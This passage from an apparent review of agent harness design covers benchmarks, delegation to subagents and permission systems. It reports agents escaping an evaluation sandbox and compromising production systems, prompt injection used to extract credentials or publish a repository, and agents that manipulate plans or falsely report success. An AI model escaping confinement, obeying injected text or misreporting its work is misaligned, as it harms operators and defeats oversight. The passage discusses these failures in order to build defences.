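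Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could confirm that the controls worked but not that the music was good. Prabaker and Wilson report that people who listened to the results thought the program was well developed but the music was poor.

The simplified harness cost less than the original, but it was also run with a different model on a different task. Rajasekaran doesn't report any runs that built the music program with sprints or the game maker without them. The conclusion that sprints had become unnecessary therefore rests on Rajasekaran's judgement as an experienced builder. That judgement is useful to other builders, but the size of the effect of removing sprints remains unknown.

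### Temporary support and lasting limits

The removal of resets and sprints fits the view that a harness mainly compensates for a model's temporary weaknesses. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) argues a strong form of this view, in which models keep gaining abilities that the harness used to supply, and engineers keep deleting the parts those abilities replace. Anthropic also ran several copies of Claude in a bare loop, with a prompt that left each copy to divide up the problem and choose what to work on next.

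More systematic comparisons have found similar results. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) found that a planning component improved accuracy for weaker models but mainly saved money for stronger ones. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 points when moved from its own harness to a generic one, while two weaker models lost 9.8.

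Better models can also benefit more from a harness component. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, regardless of how much compaction the harness allowed. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84%, because the newer models were better at choosing what to keep in their summaries. Rajasekaran likewise expects the range of useful harness designs to shift rather than shrink as models improve.

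These examples all concern capability support, which helps a model do something it would otherwise do badly. Enforcement limits what an agent can do, whether or not the agent would have chosen well. In *Agent harness engineering*, a November article for the software company Red Hat, Vaykhansky and Shaket (2026) argue that capabilities move into the model while infrastructure must enforce permissions, policy and sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment. They begin with a July 2026 incident in which a frontier laboratory's agents escaped their sandbox during an evaluation and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

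The incident is a good reason not to rely on a model's restraint. It also shows that a control outside the model can fail, since the agents escaped a sandbox. Red Hat sells this kind of infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about passwords and access tokens while building Managed Agents, its hosted service for long-running work. At first, code written by Claude ran in the same container as these credentials, so an attacker could plant instructions in something the agent read and get it to reveal the credentials. The engineers considered issuing tokens with narrower permissions, but this would have assumed that Claude couldn't do much harm with a limited token, which becomes less safe to assume as the model improves. Instead, they moved the credentials out of the container's reach. For outside services, a separate program fetches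 the credential and makes the call, so neither the agent nor the harness handles it.

Durable records also remain useful with a better model, because no model can recover events that were never stored. In the original design, the record of a session was lost if its container failed. Managed Agents writes every event to a log outside the harness and the sandbox. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. The log also preserves details that compaction would remove from the model's context, and it gives auditors a record separate from the agent's own progress file.

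However, models are starting to make some permission decisions. *Agent Harness Design* recommends separate tools for sensitive actions, so that the harness can block or log them, or ask the user to confirm them. It also describes an automatic mode in which a second copy of Claude judges whether each command is safe. Anthropic recommends this mode only for tasks whose general direction the user trusts. Red Hat objects to model-based guardrails in general because a model may be able to reason its way around them, and wants the operating system to enforce the limits. A second model is outside the agent's control, but it can make mistakes that a fixed rule would not.

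Independent checks are harder to classify because they both support the model and protect the operator. Rajasekaran treats the evaluator as support that is worth its cost only when a task exceeds what the model does reliably alone. Whether it is worth the cost also depends on the stakes. The first evaluation cost $3.24. Suppose that an inspection at that price always finds a serious fault if there is one, and that repairs cost nothing. If half of all builds have such a fault, the inspection is worthwhile when finding one is worth more than $6.48. If a better model reduces the share to 1%, finding one must be worth more than $324. A better model can therefore make the evaluator a waste of money for a hobby project while it is still worth running for a payment system.

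Anthropic's accounts from the Claude Fable 5.2 generation still describe both kinds of component. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that 1,000 agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with general tools, a shared database and several layers of safety controls. The first such proof, in September, relied on a system called Prove2Me. The later run used a newer model and many more agents, so it doesn't show that the newer model alone made Prove2Me unnecessary.

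Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, has sections on approvals, subagents and instructions written for earlier models. It also includes advice for when the agent ends its turn before finishing the work, so early stopping is still a practical concern several models after the engineers removed the resets they had built to prevent it.

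## Two studies that vary both the model and the harness

Anthropic's engineers changed their harness and their model at about the same time, so their accounts don't show how much each change contributed. Two studies from autumn 2026 can separate the effects because each tested several models in several set-ups. In September, *Beyond the Model* reported that fuller harnesses raised two strong models' scores on a programming benchmark by 6 to 9 points. A month later, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) found that success on planning problems depended mainly on the model and hardly at all on the agent architecture, meaning the control loop around the model.

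### Ten models in two coding harnesses

*Beyond the Model* covers five Qwen and five DeepSeek models. Each ran in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line, and in OpenCode, a full coding product with many more components. There were three kinds of task:

- 300 software issues to repair, from SWE-bench Pro.
- 70 programs to rebuild from scratch, from ProgramBench. The agent can run the original program but has to write its own code.
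- 54 practical tasks that require the agent to use an existing code repository, from GitTaskBench.

On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 6.0 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest DeepSeek model, it led by only two tasks out of 300. The pattern was reversed on the other two benchmarks, where only the stronger models made good use of OpenCode. The researchers suggest that issue repair follows a fairly fixed routine, which developers may also have trained models on, whereas the other tasks leave the agent to organise its own work.

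The researchers then ran the strongest model of each family on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. NanoHarness is their own extension of mini-SWE-agent.

| Harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| NanoHarness | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| OpenCode | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.3 | 52.8 |

Changing the harness changed the score by 9.5 points for Qwen and 7.6 for DeepSeek. The two models differed by only 2.3 points in mini-SWE-agent and 0.4 in Claude Code. The harness mattered more here, but mainly because the two models are about equally good. On the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, which covers a wider range, one model's scores differ by up to 19.4 points between harnesses, and Claude models differ by 22.8 points within one harness.

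The leaderboard also shows that the gap between two models can depend on the harness. Claude 4 Sonnet leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 12.1 points in mini-SWE-agent (64.9% against 52.8%), but by 4.0 points in OpenHands, a more elaborate harness (70.4% against 66.4%).

Token use varied far more than success. On SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek-V3 read 11 times as many tokens per task in OpenCode as in mini-SWE-agent, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro read 37% fewer. Qwen3.7-Max read twice as many and scored 2.7 points higher. The differences between models in the same harness were even larger. In mini-SWE-agent, the average ranged from 104,000 tokens per task for DeepSeek-V3 to 2.3 million for Qwen3.5-Plus.

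### What planning and subagents added

NanoHarness lets the researchers add each component separately to the same basic harness, so the order of additions doesn't affect the results as it could in the Battleship experiment. The table shows the change relative to mini-SWE-agent on ProgramBench.

| Added component | Score, Qwen3.7-Max | Score, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Prompt tokens, Qwen / DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
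| To-do list for planning | small gain | small gain | +21% / +4% |
| Tools for reading and editing files | +4.6 | +3.5 | +8% / +19% |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.9 | +4.5 | +7% / −10% |
| General subagents | loss | loss | +10% / +52% |
| Context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 | −54% / −77% |
| All components | +7.4 | +6.2 | +16% / +7% |

The planning component is a list of up to ten items that the agent writes and updates. The harness checks the list's format, shows it in the prompt and reminds the agent when the list is out of date. The planning component's small effect is consistent with Oota and colleagues' results for plans in the prompt.

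Whether subagents helped depended on their jobs. The general ones lowered the score. They handled the usual stages of software development, such as requirements, architecture and testing. The task-specific ones, which studied the original program's behaviour, compared the copy with it and reviewed the submission, did help. The original program gives the right output for any input, so these subagents could check their work against something outside the model. That probably explains part of their success, although the study doesn't test it separately.

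In one task, the agent in mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times without covering its main functions, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. With the complete NanoHarness, the agent ran the original 43 times and its copy passed 68%. In another task, the agent ran the original only three times before it started writing. NanoHarness raised that to 45, and the pass rate rose from 62% to 75%.

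For Qwen, the separate gains from the file tools and the task-specific subagents sum to 10.5 points, but the complete harness added only 7.4. The complete harness also included the two components that lowered the score on their own. The researchers did not test a version with only the helpful components, which might have scored higher.

### A planning problem with exact rules

ProgramBench can show whether a finished program works, but not which of the agent's decisions were mistakes. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used classical planning problems, where a program can judge every action. They define a problem as

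Π = (S, A, γ, s₀, G)

S is the set of possible states, A the set of actions, s₀ the initial state and G the set of goal states. The function γ gives the state that results from an action and is defined only when the action's preconditions hold.

One of their problems concerns two servers that can each handle three batches of traffic. Batch 1 is on server 1, batch 2 is on server 2, and batch 3 is waiting. The goal is to have all three on server 1 and to switch server 2 off. The action "power off" has a precondition and an effect:

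- **Precondition:** The server is on and its load is zero.
- **Effect:** The server is off.

The shortest plan has four actions:

1. Remove batch 2 from server 2.
2. Assign batch 2 to server 1.
3. Assign batch 3 to server 1.
4. Power off server 2.

An agent that starts with the last action, switching off server 2, breaks the precondition because the server still has a load of one. After the first action the load is zero, so the agent may switch the server off at any later point.

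The models receive the problem in ordinary English. A hidden formal version determines whether each action is allowed and whether the plan reaches the goal.

### Why acting should never be worse than planning ahead

In the *offline* condition, the model reads the description and returns a complete plan or declares the problem unsolvable. In the *online* condition, an agent can look at the current state, carry out one action at a time and submit the result. In both conditions, a single forbidden action means failure.

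An online agent can always copy an offline planner. It first collects the full description, which takes four calls: an overview, the list of objects, the list of actions and the current state. It then makes the same plan that the offline planner would have made, carries it out and submits. For a plan of n actions, this takes

4 + n + 1 calls

The server problem therefore needs nine calls, and the agent has a budget of 20. For longer problems, the budget is three times the length of the shortest plan. Every action has a fixed outcome, so a plan that is valid when written also works when the agent carries it out step by step. An agent that also checks the state along the way could do better.

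This argument proves that a suitable agent exists, not that a particular harness will produce one. If an agent does worse than the same model planning offline, the cause must be something other than the environment: how the harness presents the problem, what the agent chooses to look at, or when it commits to an action.

### What the agents did

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran four models on 50 problems, ten of them unsolvable. They compared six ways of prompting for an offline plan with three online architectures. The online architectures were plain ReAct, *Reflexion*, which adds a memory of lessons from earlier mistakes, and *Critic*, which adds a second model call that reviews each proposed action. The table gives success on the 40 solvable problems.

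| Model | Offline, plain prompt | Offline, best prompt | ReAct | Reflexion | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |

Online success ranged from 5% to 37% across models when averaged over the three architectures, but only from 19% to 23% across architectures when averaged over the models. Neither Reflexion nor Critic beat ReAct with any model. But with only 40 problems, a difference had to reach 22.5 points to be significant after correction for multiple tests, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

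Every model did worse online than offline. A forbidden action ended about two-thirds of the online runs on solvable problems and accounted for 84% of the failures. The agents had been advised to check the state when unsure, but they did so before only 7% of their actions. They also rarely noticed that a problem had no solution, recognising this in 32 of 360 runs across both conditions.

These averages leave out a large harness effect in the same data, since whether a harness requests a whole plan or one action at a time is also a design choice. Across all nine methods, average success ranges from 19% with Critic to 48% with a prompt that has the model reason before it plans, a spread of 28 points. Across the four models, it ranges from 13% to 53%, a spread of 40 points. The model still matters more, but by much less than the comparison of the three loops suggests.

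### More model calls without an exact check

Neither of the additions to ReAct, Reflexion and a critic, gave the agent a reliable way to detect a forbidden action. Reflexion wrote a lesson only after a badly formed call, such as one that named an unknown object. A forbidden action, the most common kind of failure, ended the run before the agent could learn from it. The critic was the same model reading the same history, and it could not query the state. Adding the critic left the rate of forbidden actions almost unchanged, and 15% of runs used up the call budget, compared with 0.6% for ReAct alone.

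The environment used an exact checker only to judge the agent's actions. A harness could use the same program as a gate and let the agent try again. With ReAct, GPT-4o took a forbidden action on 19 of the 40 solvable problems. If a gate had turned just half of those runs into successes, the success rate would have risen from 40% to about 64%. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend such a gate but did not test whether agents would recover.

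*SAGE* (2026) describes a gate of this kind for a simulated household. The gate consists of about 250 lines of hand-written rules and never calls a language model.

However, knowing which actions are allowed doesn't tell an agent which of them lead to the goal. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an exact simulator that lists the permitted actions and shows the result of each one. The agent solved 68 of 102 Blocksworld problems. The same model solved 65 by writing whole plans and starting again whenever a checker rejected one. With the simulator, the agent used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved problem as it did when writing whole plans. This suggests that checking each step adds little when the model can retry a whole plan using few tokens. The experiment doesn't measure the benefit of exact checking itself, because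 both versions had it.

The choice of models also limits the October study. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately used older models without built-in reasoning, because developers had designed the prompts and loops for such models. Newer ones plan far better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 harder problems and no tools:

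| System | Problems solved | Solved with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

The prompt stayed the same while the score rose from zero to 245, which is strong evidence that planning ability sits in the model. The results also weaken the older objection that models only retrieve familiar plans, because Gemini solved only 14 fewer problems when random strings replaced the names. A checker is still useful, since Gemini failed on 115 problems and a model can't guarantee that its plan is valid. The classical planners also typically needed only seconds on a single processor core.

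### Why the two studies seem to disagree

On ProgramBench, the harness gave the model better tools and a systematic way to compare the copy with the original, whereas on the planning problems, Reflexion and Critic mostly added more output from the same model.

An automated search for better harnesses suggests the same. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite a harness for terminal tasks. Its first six versions changed the prompt, the completion check or the handling of output, and all scored below the starting harness. The seventh left those parts alone, added a summary of the computer's set-up to the first prompt, and scored best in that run.

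The tasks also require different abilities. A planning problem fits in one prompt, and the difficulty is tracking the state while working out the order of actions. In a large software task, the agent must also find information, edit many files and test the result, all of which depend on the harness. The same harness can help with one task and hurt with another. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning over long inputs, mini-SWE-agent raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 44% to 100% at finding an unusual memo but lowered it from 58% to 42% on a constraint-solving task.

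Average scores can hide how much a harness affects a particular model. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking rules in five harnesses and found average scores between 87% and 92%, but one Qwen model scored 94% when a reviewer checked its work and 82% when it had to search for the policy itself.

A stronger model can depend more on the harness than a weaker one. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual office work, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92% in Claude Code and 70% in Codex, while GLM-5.1's score varied by less than one point across four harnesses.

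Some of the reported differences may be due to chance, since neither of the two main studies reports repeated runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 difficult repair tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed 26%. OpenCode's 2.7-point lead with the strongest Qwen model in *Beyond the Model* is therefore too small to rely on. The gains on ProgramBench are more convincing because they are larger and appear with both models.

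Liu and Han did find large effects for particular pairs of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, probably in part because it doesn't continue a reply that reaches the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the difficult tasks. Cost also depended on the pair. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in success.

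All three harnesses are mature products that give the model adequate access to the code, which may be why switching between them usually changes little. Changing a harness can have a much larger effect when it suits its environment badly. Liu and Han cite a test in which one harness scored 19% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73% with a complete one. In *Self-Harness* (2026), automatic edits to the harness raised GLM-5's score on AppWorld, another agent benchmark, from 44% to 85% with the same tools and budget.

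### Where the sixfold figure comes from

Lee and colleagues open their paper by claiming that changing the harness around a fixed model can produce a sixfold gap in performance. Their source is *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the test of 50 mobile-software tasks that Gertler and colleagues also cite. The figure comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which completed six of the tasks in Cursor, a commercial code editor with an agent, and one in OpenCode.

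Both harnesses attempted the same 50 tasks, so the right test looks only at tasks where one succeeded and the other failed. If OpenCode's single success was among Cursor's six, the split is five to none and the p-value is 0.06. Otherwise the split is six to one and the p-value is 0.13. The gap may still be real, since repeated runs of Opus 4.5 in two other harnesses varied by at most one task. But it is also the largest of several comparisons, and the other models show smaller or reversed gaps:

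| Model | Cursor | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| GLM-4.6 | not tested | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 0% | not tested | 6% |

Tian and colleagues checked the text of each proposed change for the expected edits without compiling or running the app, so the test also didn't show whether the software worked. A task counted as a success only if it passed every check, about nine on average. Opus 4.5 passed 28% of individual checks in Cursor, a little over twice the 12% it passed in OpenCode.

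Lee and colleagues report a broader comparison for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2, with most of the scores taken from the public leaderboard. Scores ranged from 13.9% to 37.6% across seven harnesses, a factor of 2.7. The lowest score accounts for more than half of that range, because the other six harnesses scored between 27.5% and 37.6%.

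## Subtasks handed to other agents

The subagents that helped in *Beyond the Model* could check their work against a finished program. In office work, however, the main agent often has to rely almost entirely on a subagent's report. *MS-Eval*, the delegation benchmark from October 2026, tested eight models on this kind of work. Allowing delegation turned 130 failures into successes and 124 successes into failures.

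### Office tasks with and without subagents

The 166 tasks use systems such as a university's course database, an online shop and a railway timetable. In one task, a PhD student wants a survey of research on language models. The agent has to read two web pages on how to structure a survey, choose about five papers, read the source text of each, and produce a spreadsheet and a slide presentation.

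The *main agent* can do all of this itself or give parts to subagents, which work in separate contexts and return short reports. Subagents that run at the same time form a *wave*. The researchers recommend a plan with three waves for the survey. Two subagents first examine the web pages and the available papers, then five read one paper each, and finally two write the spreadsheet and the slides.

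The researchers wrote such plans for 89 tasks and judged that a single agent could handle the other 77 efficiently. They looked for work that could run in parallel or that would fill the main agent's context with search results. A single agent might still be able to complete some of the 89 tasks.

They compared a single agent with four ways of delegating:

- **General subagents:** The main agent can call a planner and an explorer, which may only read, and a coder, which may also write.
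- **Specialised subagents:** The planner stays, but four read-only researchers and two writers replace the other two. One researcher handles academic papers, for example, and one writer produces office documents.
- **Planner first:** The subagents are the general ones, but the main agent must call the read-only planner before it does anything else, and then follow the plan.
- **Supplied plan:** The main agent receives the researchers' own delegation plan.

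To measure speed, the researchers counted *critical steps*:

CSteps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

The total is the sum of steps across the stages of a run, but only the slowest subagent's steps count in each wave. If three subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the wave adds 30 to the total, although the operator pays for all 52.

The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The last three columns are ratios to the single agent's results, calculated from the study's scores on tasks where the main agent delegated. The step and cost figures cover only solved tasks.

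| Set-up | Delegated without need | Missed a useful delegation | Success | Critical steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General subagents | 9.0% | 52.8% | 0.95 | 1.04 | 2.2 |
| Specialised subagents | 57.1% | 16.8% | 1.02 | 1.08 | 2.0 |
| Planner first | 61.0% | 15.7% | 0.92 | 1.38 | 2.4 |
| Supplied plan | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3.2 |

Making the planner compulsory caused an agent that had delegated too little to delegate too much, even though the available subagents were the same. This was also the slowest and least successful of the four set-ups. A planner whose job is to divide up work probably tends to do so even when the task doesn't need it. But these results come from a single model, and each set-up delegated on a different selection of tasks, so small differences between set-ups mean little.

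Even giving the agent the researchers' own plans did not raise the success rate. The plans cut the critical steps by 13% but more than tripled the cost. *MS-Eval* still ranks this set-up first on its overall index, because the index multiplies the benefits of delegation by how closely the agent matched those same plans. Before that multiplication, the set-up scored 42.2%, slightly below the 43.8% for specialised subagents.

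### Results for eight models

All eight models ran with specialised subagents. The next table again shows cost as a ratio to the single agent's cost, counting only solved tasks where the main agent delegated.

| Model | Failures rescued | Successes lost | Change in success rate, in points | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 26 | 9 | +10.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 20 | 3 | +10.2 | 1.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 16 | 9 | +4.2 | 1.5 |
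| MiniMax-M3 | 26 | 20 | +3.6 | 1.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 7 | 5 | +1.2 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11 | 11 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 22 | −4.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 45 | −21.7 | 2.6 |

The comparison uses one pair of runs per task and model. If delegation made no difference, rescues and losses would be about equal. Only the splits for Kimi, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Sol are too uneven to explain by chance.

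Delegation did not cause all the gains. In 13 of Kimi's 26 rescued tasks and 24 of MiniMax's 26, the main agent never called a subagent. The delegation set-ups add rules and examples to the main agent's prompt, which may have changed how it worked alone, or the second run may have gone better by chance. The evidence that delegation helped is clearer for Qwen. The researchers attribute 14 of its 20 rescues to subagents, mostly because the subagents checked and repaired work or ran in parallel.

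The step limits also favoured delegation. The harness limited each agent to 100 steps, so a team could do far more work than a single agent. In one task, Kimi reached the limit when working alone but succeeded in 67 critical steps when it divided the reading among subagents.

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on 94% of the tasks that didn't need delegation, and its average cost rose by $4.20 per task. This is a poor result for a strong model, but the harness was built on Kimi-Code, a coding agent from Kimi's developer. GPT-5.6 Sol might delegate better in a harness tuned by its own developer.

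### How delegation goes wrong

More than half of the 124 lost successes happened because an error or an unchecked result passed from one agent to the next. This caused 33 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 45 losses and 14 of Claude's 22, according to the researchers' own classification of the runs.

In one of these tasks, the agent had to report the workload of teaching assistants. A subagent took a few steps to read the course database and returned a summary that left out details the other subagents needed. Those subagents wrote the spreadsheet and the messages using only the summary, and the task failed after 41 critical steps. GPT-5.6 Sol working alone had solved it in 21.

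Delegation also adds work even when nothing goes wrong. For a literature review, DeepSeek sensibly sent five subagents to read about five topics in parallel. It then had a sixth write the short final document, which took 70 steps. The whole run took 97 critical steps, compared with 51 for the single agent. Subagents can also multiply token use when each carries its own large context.

Whether subagents save time depends on how the main agent schedules them. On a course-enrolment task, GLM-5.3 ran its subagents in parallel and finished in 23 critical steps instead of 36. On the same task, GPT-5.6 Sol ran four subagents one after another and needed 63 steps instead of 25.

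A subagent may also be unable to tell whether its part serves the larger purpose. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposed framework from Google DeepMind, borrows the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that someone carries out without questioning them. In a chain of agents, a slight misunderstanding of the goal can pass through every agent because each instruction looks acceptable by itself. Someone can also misuse the chain by dividing a harmful project into parts that all look harmless.

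### What a delegation has to specify

The recommended plan for the survey task is unusually explicit about what each subagent needs. For a subagent that reads one paper, the delegation covers six things:

- **Goal:** Extract the paper's method, main dataset and key finding, and count its sections.
- **Context:** The paper's exact identifier and title. The plan forbids shorthand such as "paper row 3", which means nothing to an agent that can't see the list.
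- **Permitted tools:** The tools for reading papers, and nothing that writes files.
- **Authority to delegate:** None.
- **Form of the result:** One short record with its sources and a note of anything missing or contradictory.
- **Acceptance test:** The main agent confirms that each of the five identifiers appears exactly once before it passes the records on.

The acceptance test is the weakest of these. It would catch a missing or duplicated paper, but not a wrong account of its findings. The main agent would have to open the paper to catch that, which undoes some of the saving from delegation.

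The web research harness in *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires more context than this. The main agent must explain why the subtask matters, what it has already established, what remains uncertain and which approaches have failed. Subagents that received only an instruction tended to search aimlessly or recheck facts the main agent had already confirmed. Each subagent must cite a web address for every important conclusion so that the main agent can check it.

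Lan and colleagues tested the harness with DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 questions from BrowseComp. The model scored 47.7% without subagents, 50.0% with a bare tool for calling them, and 57.7% with the full harness. If the scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the ten-point gain from no subagents to the full harness is about 0 to 20 points. The full harness also encouraged the model to delegate more often, so the experiment doesn't show how much the better briefs contributed.

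Tomašev and colleagues propose *contract-first decomposition*, under which an agent may hand over a subtask only if it can verify the result precisely. If it can't, it must divide the subtask further until the pieces match the available checks, such as unit tests or formal proofs. This works well for code, but dividing a literature review into smaller pieces doesn't produce a test of whether the review missed the most important paper.

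### Who answers for a subagent's mistake

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish delegation from splitting a task, because delegation also transfers authority and responsibility. If agent A gives a task to agent B, and B passes part of it to agent C, B must verify C's work and remains answerable to A for the whole task. A checks B's work and the signed record that B verified C's. If C's error causes a loss, A claims against B, and B claims against C.

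People can't realistically audit the tenth agent in a chain of delegation. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for renewed authority. A permanent record of who delegated what to whom would let an auditor trace a failure.

The proposal is designed for markets in which different owners' agents hire one another, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It fits a single harness less well. SearchSwarm's subagents, for example, are further calls to the same model, so they have no money or separate reputation to lose. The record of delegations still helps identify which call introduced an error, but the people who built and ran the system remain responsible for the result.

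### Giving a subagent fewer permissions than its parent

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, turn limits on delegated authority into rules that a program can enforce. An agent may use a resource only if it meets two conditions:

allowed(r) = in_scope(r) ∩ delegated(r)

The first set contains the agents with an active session in the part of the organisation that holds resource r. The second contains the agents connected by a chain of valid delegations to a person who may use r. The program checks both conditions at every request, so access ends when a delegation expires or someone closes the session.

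A delegation can have limits on scope, time and depth. A depth of 0 means the agent can't delegate further, and a depth of 1 allows one more level. The table adapts an example from Ibrahim and Li. Alice, a developer, delegates to a planning agent until midnight with a depth of 1. The planner then gives narrower permissions to two subagents.

| Permission | Alice | Planner | Document reader | Coding agent |
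|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the design documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change the code repository | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delegate further | Yes | One level | No | No |
| Expires | Never | Midnight | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

Suppose an attacker has hidden text in a design document that tells agents to publish the repository's contents. The agent reading the document may try to obey. The program refuses the request because no delegation gives that agent access to the repository.

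This protection covers only the reader's own actions. If the reader repeats the instruction in its report and the planner acts on it, the planner can request that the coding agent publish the code. The coding agent has permission to change the repository, so the request may pass every check. Ibrahim and Li prove that every action their rules allow traces back to a person with the right permission, but not that the person would have wanted the action.

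The rules for agents add little delay. In simulated organisations with up to 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, at most about a third longer than without the rules. In the largest tests, however, a few slow checks more than doubled the average check time. Ibrahim and Li describe depth limits but leave them out of their core model. They also leave each organisation to define what counts as a narrower scope. All the protection depends on every request going through the checking program.

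### Checking a plan and repairing it after a failure

*Kaer*, a harness by Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), addresses the planner's side of the problem. The user first chooses which capabilities a task may use, such as web access or a database. A model then proposes a sequence of subtasks, and a program accepts the plan only if every subtask meets four conditions:

1. The assigned agent offers all the capabilities that the subtask uses.
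2. The task is allowed to use all of them.
3. If the subtask needs an earlier agent's output, that agent's policy permits the transfer.
4. A later subtask uses the output, unless this is the last subtask.

The first two conditions amount to C_subtask ⊆ C_agent ∩ C_task. During execution, a gateway blocks any call outside the capabilities the current subtask requires, even if the agent is capable of making it.

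When an agent fails, it must report the failure to the planner by choosing from a fixed list of conditions, such as "input artifact absent" or "budget exhausted". The planner then proposes a repair built from seven operations: rerunning a subtask, rewording it, changing its capabilities, giving it to another agent, inserting a subtask, removing one, and changing which outputs a subtask receives.

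Suppose a coding agent needs a dataset that isn't in its files. It reports the missing input, and the planner inserts a subtask for a web agent to download the dataset, then routes the result to the coding agent. Completed subtasks stay as they are. The program checks the revised plan against the same four conditions, and only the user can approve a capability outside the original set.

Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on 14 tasks that no initial plan could fully anticipate. They ran each task five times under ordinary conditions and did separate runs in which one agent tried to manipulate the plan. They compared Kaer with Magentic-One, whose planner reads every agent's reply and has none of Kaer's checks, and with ControlValve, which fixes the permitted sequence of agents in advance.

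| System | Completed, GPT-5.6 Sol | Completed, GPT-5.6 Terra | Completed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Attacks blocked, Sol | Attacks blocked, Terra | Attacks blocked, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 64.3% | 65.7% | 41.4% | 92.3% | 88.0% | 79.9% |
| Kaer with free-text failure reports | 74.3% | 60.0% | 51.4% | 75.7% | 76.3% | 72.3% |
| Magentic-One | 91.4% | 78.6% | 84.3% | 35.0% | 47.8% | 50.1% |
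| ControlValve | 54.3% | 34.3% | 54.3% | 69.8% | 80.4% | 78.7% |

Kaer blocked the most attacks with every model but completed fewer tasks than the unchecked system. Part of this loss occurs because agents can report failures only from a fixed list. If an agent discovers that the revenue figures are on an investor web page, it cannot tell the planner where they are. The planner receives only a report that the information is missing, and may send agents to look in the wrong place until the repair budget runs out. Allowing free-text reports raised completion with two of the three models but weakened security with all three.

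Kaer also replans only after a reported failure. In about a third of DeepSeek's failed runs that produced wrong results, every agent reported success. These are subtask-level false passes, like the misleading summary in *MS-Eval*. Mallick and colleagues added a model that checks each output, which raised DeepSeek's completion rate to match ControlValve's. Against an attacker that always reported success, the check raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8% with both GPT models.

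Kaer's agents don't see the overall task or the rest of the plan, whereas SearchSwarm's agents get a detailed briefing. Kaer's approach limits what a malicious agent can learn, but it also gives an honest agent less chance of noticing that its instruction doesn't serve the user's goal.

### A thousand agents and a proof checker

The largest team in the evidence so far is Anthropic's 1,000 agents, which reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They wrote the proof in a formal language, so a program could verify every step.

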